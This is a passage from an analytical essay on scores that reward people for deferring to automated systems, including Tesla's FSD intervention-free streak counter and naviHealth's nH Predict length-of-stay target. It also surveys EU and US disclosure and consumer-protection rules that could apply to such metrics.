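The best-known streak belongs to David Moss, who lives in Washington state and sells laser-scanning equipment. On 27 July 2026 he announced that his Model 3 had passed 20,000 miles without an intervention. His streak had been 8,767 miles in mid-June, so the car had since covered about 250 miles a day. Moss thanked three friends for helping to drive. He passed 25,000 miles in August, according to ITHome's *特斯拉车主FSD连续零干预行驶超4万公里创纪录* (2026).

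SlashGear reports that Moss had to put up with "massive potholes" and with the car getting somewhat lost in parking lots. Tesla lists pothole avoidance as a future improvement, so for now a driver who sees a pothole can either steer around it and lose the streak or drive over it. These problems are less serious than failing to stop for a train, but they suggest that Moss let the car keep driving where many people would have taken over. Critics on Reddit objected to this use of the feature, and SlashGear mentions fears that other drivers will take streaks too far.

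It is somewhat reassuring that a very long count did not stop Moss from taking over in January, when he ended an earlier streak of 12,961 miles in snow and extreme cold in rural Wisconsin. Tesla introduced its counter four months later, and a tracker run by a Tesla influencer had recorded the earlier miles. Moss already wanted to show what the software could do, so Tesla's display cannot have created that ambition, though it may encourage others to share it.

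A rough calculation suggests how unusual Moss's record is. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent*, by the site's editor, Fred Lambert, cites data suggesting that FSD v14 can travel a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. If these happened at random, once every 2,000 miles on average, the chance of going 20,000 miles without needing one would be about 1 in 22,000. Moss may have driven on easier roads than most, used software that had improved since Lambert's figure, or sat through situations that other drivers would have called critical, and the counter would show the same number in each case.

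### The case for the counter

Electrek interprets the counter as an attempt to discourage unnecessary interventions. Some interventions probably are unnecessary, such as when a nervous driver brakes for a pedestrian the car has already begun to slow for. A driver who makes fewer interventions like this becomes a better supervisor, provided they still take over when they need to.

Taking over also remains easy, since the driver only has to press the brake or turn the wheel, and a streak has no cash value. Many drivers never build up a long streak because they have to take over at security gates and narrow drive-throughs. Tesla North reports that such stops reset the count. These drivers may rarely have enough miles to be worth protecting, so any effect may be concentrated in a minority with very long streaks, as with GitHub's streaks.

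A driver can protect a streak in a way that improves safety. Driving by hand does not reset the count, so they could start a trip themselves in heavy snow and switch FSD on only when the road is clear.

Drivers may also learn from the counter how reliable FSD is on their own routes. Someone whose count never passes 20 miles on the way to work has learned that the car needs frequent help there. But a long count is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If critical interventions occurred at random, on average once every 2,000 miles, 61% of 1,000-mile stretches would pass without one. If they occurred once every 20,000 miles, 95% would. A driver who reaches 1,000 miles therefore cannot tell which rate applies to their car.

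The count is also highest when a driver has had the longest time to relax. Lambert has tested Tesla's driver-assistance systems for over a decade and found himself becoming complacent with v14 because he often travelled hundreds of miles without having to intervene. He would probably have become complacent without a counter too, since boredom and growing trust make people less watchful.

Tesla has tightened its monitoring of drivers since it introduced the counter. The August release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) list better tracking of the driver's gaze and a way to view and share FSD statistics from a phone. Better tracking should catch more people who look away, but it is less likely to catch someone who is watching the stopped traffic and has decided to wait another second before taking over.

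Tesla does not explain in its release notes why it added the counter. The closest it comes to an explanation is *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), a short article it published in March about Moss's drive from California to South Carolina. Tesla presents the trip, which he completed with "zero interventions", as a demonstration of FSD's reliability. Readers could easily conclude that a good trip is one in which the driver does nothing.

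Tesla also earns money when people value FSD enough to keep paying for it, at up to $99 a month in the United States. *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's count of 1.74 million active subscriptions includes people who bought FSD outright. The count follows the definition in chief executive Elon Musk's 2025 pay package. Tesla therefore benefits when drivers use FSD more, though this doesn't prove that it added the counter to sell subscriptions.

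### What regulators require

UN Regulation 171 contains the main international rules for systems like FSD. It covers cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. Drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system, according to the introduction published by UNECE (2024), the UN body that hosts the negotiations.

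FSD does not comply with all of these rules, so Tesla applied for exemptions. It asked to let FSD start manoeuvres by itself and to stop reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, provided the car could monitor them visually. It also asked to let FSD start a manoeuvre even when the car had just warned the driver about inattention. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, according to AllMind's *Tesla adds 'streaks' and other stats*. This was the first approval in the European Union.

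According to Tesla's evidence for Europe, drivers in North America had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, or about 13 million. Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. It acknowledges that this comparison does not control for weather, traffic or time of day, so the difference may arise because people use FSD when driving is easier. Tesla compiled this evidence before it introduced the counter, so none of it can show how a visible streak affects drivers.

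None of the five exemptions Tesla requested concerns a display of streaks, and it is unclear whether European cars show the counter. In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany objected that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). A proposed amendment to Regulation 171, summarised in *UN R171* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would strengthen monitoring of inattentive drivers and require manufacturers to monitor and report on their systems in use.

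US politicians have focused on Tesla's crash statistics. On 16 June, a month after the counter appeared, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to examine them. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), does not mention the counter. Citing a Reuters investigation, they argue that Tesla makes FSD look safer than it is. For instance, Tesla compared crashes severe enough to set off its cars' airbags with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet.

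The senators' complaint about timing matters for takeovers. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA requires companies to report crashes if it was on within the previous 30. Suppose FSD heads towards a barrier and the driver takes over too late to avoid hitting it. If they take over eight seconds before impact, the crash appears in the federal reports but not in Tesla's FSD figures; if they take over three seconds before, it appears in both. A change in how long drivers wait to take over could alter Tesla's FSD crash rate even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

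NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so it cannot calculate crash rates from the crash reports. The senators want it to collect mileage data, and warn that misleading statistics can lead drivers to over-rely on FSD. Neither NHTSA nor the RDW appears to have commented publicly on the counter, and no published evidence links it to a crash.

### Data that would test the concern

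No one has published a comparison of how quickly drivers took over before and after 17 May, but Tesla could make one from its own records. For each takeover, it could measure how long the driver waited after a hazard appeared, how close the car came to a collision and how hard the driver braked. It could also count how often automatic emergency braking activated while FSD was driving.

Slower reactions among drivers with long streaks would not prove that the counter caused the delay, because trust and boredom also grow with each uneventful mile. Tesla could separate these effects if its logs from before the counter was displayed include how far each driver had gone since last taking over. If delays grew with distance only after May, or grew much faster after May, the display would be the likely cause. Tesla could also check whether drivers wait longer to take over at 990 miles than at 1,010.

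Tesla often changes the driving software and the screen in the same update, so a randomised trial that hid the counter from some drivers but kept the software otherwise identical would be more convincing. The staggered release is only a rough substitute. Canadian owners of older cars got the streak animations in July with a separate version of FSD, according to iPhone in Canada's *Tesla 2026 Summer Update Revealed, FSD 14 Lite Hits Canada* (2026), so their cars also drive differently.

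Electrek has asked Tesla to publish intervention data for its whole fleet. In the meantime, outsiders can use data from services that owners connect to their cars. Tessie's *About Self-Driving Stats* describes records of which parts of each trip FSD drove. Those records could show whether takeovers became rarer after May. A researcher would also need to know what was in front of the car to tell whether drivers had needed to take over when they didn't.

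## naviHealth: a reported target for staying close to the algorithm

naviHealth manages care for American health insurers. Its former employees say they risked their jobs if patients stayed in nursing homes much longer than an algorithm had projected, whereas a Tesla driver who takes over loses only a number on a screen. The employees had only a percentage that supervisors checked, with no badges or streaks. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT investigated the company in 2023, in four articles that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

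### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. About half of those eligible choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides their benefits. After leaving hospital, some members of these plans need weeks of nursing or therapy in a nursing home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay. A private insurer saves money when patients leave the nursing home sooner.

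UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. By 2023 naviHealth was also working for Humana and many regional insurers. Including UnitedHealth's own plans, it managed this care for plans with more than 15 million members, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how many days the patient will spend in the nursing home, how much therapy they will need and when they will leave.

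Past stays are an imperfect guide to what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that people also leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The projection is also an average for similar patients, so someone sicker than average will often need longer. naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

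Several former employees still found the tool helpful. One supported it because patients generally want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Nursing homes had also profited for years from keeping people longer than necessary. These employees objected mainly to how managers used the projections.

### Who decides

naviHealth's case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are mostly nurses and therapists. They enter the patient's details into nH Predict, collect the medical records and decide whether to press for more care or recommend ending payment. A physician, called a medical director, makes the decision to deny coverage.

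UnitedHealth Group gives a similar account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It adds that coordinators can approve further care themselves but cannot deny it, and that they use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review. It maintains that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

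Even on this account, a target for coordinators could affect coverage. A coordinator can approve another week, which lets the patient stay, or refer the case to a medical director, who may end coverage. A target that makes coordinators less willing to approve more days would produce more referrals and probably more denials, even though medical directors would still sign the denials.

Former case managers told STAT they had less power than this, and that physicians rejected most of their requests to extend a stay. In 2021, employees complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and trains physicians to read every document in a case.

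### From 3% to 1%

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target measures adherence, because a case manager's result gets worse when they get a patient more days than the algorithm projected. Zara, by contrast, showed its managers a revenue figure and left them free to override its pricing tool.

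Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a projected nursing home stay of 16.6 days. A 3% margin on that projection is about half a day, and a 1% margin is about four hours. Her case is only an illustration, because her stay was in 2019, before these targets, and she had a different insurer.

naviHealth also applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. This gives the case manager more room than four hours for any one patient, but not much. One case manager had 27 patients on the list when STAT visited. At 16.6 days each, their projected stays would total 448 days, with a margin of 13.4 days at 3% and 4.5 days at 1%. An organisation of nursing homes described a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. That patient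 alone would have used up either margin, unless others went home early.

Even a perfect algorithm would leave much of the result to chance. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around the projection with a standard deviation of 8 days, an invented figure. If every patient stays exactly as long as they need, the case manager will still miss the target quite often:

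| Patients | Total projected days | Chance of missing a 3% target | Chance of missing a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 448 | 37% | 46% |
| 500 | 8,300 | 8% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

A spokesperson told STAT that naviHealth based the 1% target on company-wide data, which may explain why the margin is so narrow. Long and short stays average out over 100,000 patients, but often do not over the 500 or so that one case manager might handle in a year. A case manager's surest way to meet the target is to send some patients home early.

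The two targets may not be comparable. The 2023 document included "short stays", when a patient quickly returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, the new target was less strict than it looks, because each short stay leaves more days for other patients. A patient who got worse and went back to hospital would also improve the case manager's figure.

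### Pressure on case managers

Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case does not show that someone could be fired for missing the target alone.

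In the acceptance-threshold model, the score loss *s* for someone in Lynch's position includes the risk of losing their income. The patient bears most of the harm from a wrong decision, so the stakes for the case manager may be smaller, though former employees also described a conflict with their consciences.

Managers discouraged overrides in other ways. A training document gave case managers an answer for nurses who thought a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the projection already accounted for the severity of similar patients' conditions. This was followed by the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

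Supervisors also tracked how many patients appealed, and Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her number of appeals was too high. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, which would count against the length-of-stay target, so a patient who challenged a wrong denial could make the case manager look worse on both measures.

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It told STAT that it judges employees on many factors, not only on how closely they keep to the projections. According to the naviHealth spokesperson, supervisors respond to a missed target by looking for possible reasons, and the company does not apply the target to an individual patient's care. In these statements, the companies dispute how managers used the target but do not deny that it existed.

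### The alleged 90% error rate

Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth (the Lokken case) and Humana (the Barrows case) over nH Predict. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had "a 90% error rate". They base this on a belief they have not yet had to prove, that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal.

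The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of them. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People may be more likely to appeal when their case is strong, which would make the 90% figure too high for denials in general. But many patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

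The 0.2% figure may not apply here, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. STAT reports that Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against decisions to end rehabilitation services in 2022, up from about 96,000 in 2020. These counts do not give an appeal rate without the number of denials.

The success rate also depends on which appeals are counted. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost two appeals before winning the third, when a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay in full. Other patients won an appeal, received a new denial within days and had to appeal again, so one person could account for several reversals.

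A reversed denial is evidence of a bad coverage decision, but not necessarily of a bad forecast. To measure the tool's errors, researchers would have to compare its projections with the care patients needed, including patients who were never denied coverage. Comparing projections with actual stays would not be enough, because if case managers hold stays to the projected length, the projections will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave.

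### What the courts have decided

The lawsuits add little independent evidence of the target so far. The Lokken plaintiffs cite STAT's article as their source for the target. The Barrows plaintiffs allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the 1% target. But they cite the same article, which is about UnitedHealth, and note that Humana uses the same tool.

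In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that it broke this promise by using nH Predict instead. They also claim that members overpaid for their plans as a result (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

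The target became an issue in a dispute over which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs claimed that naviHealth evaluates coordinators "directly on their adherence to nH Predict's outputs". UnitedHealth Group replied that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny care. It offered documents to show that directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

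Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely sided with the plaintiffs on this point. In her *Order* of 9 March (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), she called documents about coordinators "directly relevant". UnitedHealth must produce records of how coordinators, and medical directors who make recommendations about this care, were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The records must go back to November 2017, before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare, so the plaintiffs can look for changes after nH Predict was introduced. Elkins refused their request for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records. She did not rule on whether the target was lawful, and she deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

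Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled. The plaintiffs put the rate at 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. It is unclear how much of the rise, if any, came from a target, because naviHealth took over managing this care in 2019 and had separate rules limiting which requests its front-line staff could approve.

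Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith to proceed in the Humana case in August 2025. Three former naviHealth employees handed over documents in May 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). The parties do not describe the documents' contents, so the public cannot tell whether the documents mention a target.

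Both groups of plaintiffs want to represent all affected members as a class, which requires a court's permission. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, in its *Order* (2026), gave the Barrows plaintiffs until 15 October to ask for it and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond, with the final written argument due in April. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the Lokken plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. She may have changed these dates since, as Georgetown Law lists further scheduling orders in August and September. Its list, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on class status or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. On the published timetables, neither court is likely to decide on class status before spring 2027.

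### Medicare's rules and California's SB 1120

Since January 2024, Medicare has required private insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, and has barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

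In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, which blanket rules cannot replace. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, told STAT that building an algorithm into performance goals would violate this ruling. naviHealth says its physicians assess each patient individually.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further in regulating the software. It bars an algorithm from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. The tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, may not rely solely on group data, and may not replace the judgment of health-care providers. The law probably does not cover the Medicare Advantage plans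 in these lawsuits, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them, so it matters more for other health insurance sold in California.

Neither Medicare's algorithm rules nor SB 1120 expressly prohibits an adherence target for employees. A target could still be evidence of a violation, for example if records showed that case managers stopped requesting care that patients qualified for as they approached the 1% limit. But an inspector who examined only the software and the signed denials would miss a target that appears in staff appraisals. An insurer could have a physician review every denial and still expect the case manager who prepares the file to stay within 1% of the algorithm.

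## What vendors and employers must disclose about these metrics

People who are scored on how they use an AI might reasonably ask what the score measures, whether overriding the AI lowers it, and who benefits when it rises. The stock planner may not know whether changing an order from forty crates to thirty-nine counts as an override, or whether the software company's fee depends on how many suggestions the shops accept.

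Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law specifically about these scores. The planner has to rely on general rules about AI, personal data, work and consumer protection, which give different rights to employees, consumers and business customers.

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique noticeably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

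The planner's acceptance percentage would probably not meet these conditions, because it is displayed openly and a few crates of spoiled fruit are not significant harm. A hospital system that secretly marked nurses down for questioning its advice would come closer to meeting them. The ban also doesn't require anyone to explain a score, so a vendor could comply without telling the planner anything about it.

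The Act's more detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the vendor must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and how people can oversee it. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that overseers can override it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out, and must tell workers before using it on them.

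These duties do not yet apply to workplace systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment among the systems whose deadline moved. The new deadline is 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Even then, vendors will owe their instructions to the employer rather than to the person being scored. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes software that evaluates workers, but not software that orders fruit. A simple percentage score may not count as AI, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output and a percentage takes only arithmetic. A vendor that built an override penalty into a high-risk system might struggle to show that overseers were free to disregard its advice, but this argument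 is untested because the Act does not mention incentives. Cars mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

For now, European employees get more from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. An employer that records how often a named planner overrides the software must tell the planner why it collects the data and who receives it. The planner can also ask for a copy of the data. If software alone made a decision with serious consequences, such as a dismissal, the planner could ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The employer usually doesn't have to provide that information if a regional manager reads the planner's override percentage and then decides. It could therefore meet its obligations with a general notice about reviewing performance, without explaining what counts as an override.

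### Ride-hailing acceptance rates

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have stronger rights on paper. The app offers a driver a trip, which the driver can accept or decline. The acceptance rate is an adherence metric because it measures the share of offers accepted. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, describes Uber drivers who had to keep a high acceptance rate or risk losing access to the app, and who had to accept trips without knowing the destination.

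A hypothetical app pays a weekly bonus of €30 to drivers who accept at least 85% of offers, and a driver has accepted 84 of 99. The next offer pays €6 for 27 minutes of driving, less than the €8.10 the driver would usually make in that time at €18 an hour. Declining it would leave the rate at 84% and cost the driver the bonus, so they accept. Unlike in the planner's case, the software is meant to serve the passenger and the platform as well as the driver, so a refusal can be right for the driver and wrong for the passenger.

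Platforms often add prompts to these rates. In *Platform work* (2025), Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes messages telling drivers who are about to log off that they are a few euros short of a target or a few rides from completing a streak. One app offered the next ride before the current one had ended and highlighted the option to keep driving. This was so effective that drivers overworked and burned out, and the company eventually dropped it. Eurofound also reports that drivers push back, for example by staying out of an area together until fares rise.

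Article 9 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a platform to tell workers what it monitors and why. If software makes or supports decisions about their work, the platform must also disclose the software's main parameters, their relative importance and how a worker's behaviour affects the outcome. The platform must provide this information in plain language by the worker's first working day.

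A driver whose bonus or future offers depend on the acceptance rate should therefore learn what the rate counts and that declining a trip lowers it. The platform's duty is less clear when a rate or streak appears on the screen but affects no decision. The platform would have to disclose that it monitors acceptance and why, but perhaps not how it calculates the figure. The directive also does not expressly require a platform to say how much it earns when drivers decline less often, though an honest account of why it monitors acceptance might come close to revealing this.

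Two other provisions go beyond disclosure. Article 12 forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, but it protects only people with an employment relationship, and many drivers are self-employed. Article 10 requires platforms to give the staff who oversee automated decisions the authority to override those decisions, and forbids platforms to dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing their job. A platform that disciplined them for missing a target like naviHealth's would probably break this rule. Overseers outside platform work appear to have no equivalent protection.

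Most European drivers cannot yet use these rights because a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due on 2 December 2026. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which found on 1 December that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) counted four countries. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill this autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

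In the other 23 countries, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The driver can still use the GDPR to ask for their own acceptance data.

### Consumers and advertisers in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects only consumers. It can therefore apply to a Tesla owner, who is usually a consumer, but not to an agency that manages Google ads. The directive bars companies from misleading people, or leaving out important information, in ways likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a product, keep it or go on paying for it.

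The directive could apply to Tesla's mile counter if the display misled owners about how reliable the software is and they kept subscribing as a result. It does not clearly cover the counter's effect on whether drivers take over, because a decision to brake is not a transaction.

The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing their screens to deceive or manipulate users, who can include businesses. Under the law, the European Commission may issue guidance on practices such as repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. Google's dismissed recommendations can come back after a while, so an advertiser could argue that Google does this. But the ban covers only services that spread users' content to the public. YouTube is such a service, but it is debatable whether the private dashboard where an advertiser sees the optimization score is part of one.

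An EU regulation on how platforms treat business users also requires them to explain what determines a seller's ranking. It excludes most online advertising tools, so it probably does not cover the score, and the Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. The Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology companies, requires Google to give advertisers data for checking their ads independently. An advertiser could use this data to test whether a campaign improved after a recommendation, but the duty does not cover how Google assigns points. EU rules on misleading advertising also protect businesses, and could apply if Google or Meta made a false claim about what a higher score achieves.

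On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive and may soon give consumers more protection. Its ban on deceptive interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, not only platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

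*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It would require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended that effect or should have foreseen it. The features covered include streaks, according to *Сова Duolingo больше не будет нервировать* (Москаль, 2026). Tesla owners might therefore gain the right to hide the mile counter if regulators decided that it encouraged compulsive use. The proposal would not help a planner, because it covers only how businesses treat consumers.

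The EU's parliament and member governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law entered into force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the definition of addictive design could include any absorbing book or television programme. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by contrast, criticises the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users.

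The European Commission already uses the Digital Services Act against some engaging designs. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless feed could put people on "autopilot", and suggested that TikTok change its design (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok rejects the finding.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices or conduct. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC also protects small businesses and gig workers. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle FTC claims that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn.

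The FTC's test for deception includes consumers' conduct, so it covers a driver's decision to brake better than the EU's test does. If Tesla led drivers to believe that a long count proved the car could drive safely alone, the FTC could argue that Tesla had misled them about when to take over. Tesla would reply that it tells drivers not to become complacent. Unfairness would be harder to prove because a driver can avoid most of the danger by braking.

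These powers do not create a general duty to explain a score, and the FTC has to bring a case to use them. In its largest recent case about manipulative design, which involved unintended spending, Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. No FTC case appears to concern a score for following an AI.

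California has gone further than the federal government on automated decisions. Rules under its privacy law took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using covered technology must comply with the main duties by 1 January 2027. These duties apply when software wholly or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about pay, dismissal, work assignments, loans or health care. Businesses must explain beforehand what the software is for, what kinds of personal information affect its output and how they use that output. A Californian driver whose acceptance rate automatically determines which trips they get should therefore receive an explanation, although businesses can withhold trade secrets.

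A business avoids these duties if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. Under California's test, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

An adherence metric could undermine the last two parts. Suppose a loan officer may override a credit model but loses a bonus for doing so more than twice a month. The officer still has formal authority, but might stop examining applications after the second override. The rules don't expressly cover incentives, so a regulator would have to argue from the records that the officer had not really analysed the output. Either way, the explanation of the loan decision would go to the applicant. The officer would get an explanation of the bonus decision only if software made it without real human involvement.

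An older California law comes closer to requiring the disclosures the planner needs. Since 2022, employers at large warehouses have had to give workers a written description of each quota and of any discipline for missing it. A similar law for scores would require the employer to tell the planner what the percentage counts and what happens when it falls, but not who profits from a higher score. California's legislature passed a broader bill on automated management in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

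Financial regulators have tried to change designs directly. In December 2020 Massachusetts accused the trading app Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade, in breach of its duty to act in their interest. Robinhood challenged the state's rule on that duty and lost in Massachusetts's highest court in 2023. It settled for $7.5 million in January 2024 and agreed to stop using features such as celebratory images tied to frequent trading. The duty came from securities law, so it doesn't protect people using an ordering system or driving a car.

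In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive software to guide customers' behaviour. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. Brokers and advisers objected that the rule covered far too much ordinary software, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

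### Applying the rules to four designs

In the table, "clear" means a rule plainly applies, even if it requires only a general answer. "Arguable" means the rule might apply, depending on how a court or regulator interprets it.

| Design | What the number counts | That overriding lowers it | Who gains when it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's optimization score | Arguable: EU platform and advertising rules, FTC | Arguable: same rules | Arguable: only if Google's silence misleads |
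| AI-use leaderboards | Clear in part: GDPR and California privacy law | Not relevant: overriding does not lower a token count | None found |
| Tesla's mile counter | Arguable: EU consumer law, FTC | Arguable: same rules | Arguable: only if Tesla's silence misleads |
| naviHealth's target | Clear in part for any staff in California; none found elsewhere | None found | None found |

The clear requirements concern notices about personal data. Meta and Amazon must tell employees in the EU and California what kinds of data they collect and for what purpose. They would not have to explain how a leaderboard converts that data into a rank. Nor would they have to say whether managers look at the rank, unless that is one of the purposes. Published accounts differ on how much the numbers mattered at each company, which is probably what employees most wanted to know.

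Google's help pages already cover much of what an advertiser might ask, but not how each uplift is calculated. Tesla's release notes do not define "intervention".

The disclosure gap is widest for naviHealth. Its case managers knew they had a target for matching the algorithm, since supervisors checked it, but the patients whose care could depend on it did not. Medicare's rules and California's SB 1120 govern how an insurer decides on care, but neither expressly requires the insurer to tell patients that the person preparing their file has such a target.

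### Does disclosure work?

Even a complete explanation might not change what people do. In the best-known test, *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. Each form came with some options already selected, which favoured either prolonging life or comfort. The researchers told some participants about the preselected options before they answered and others only afterwards, with a chance to revise. People still tended to keep the preselected options.

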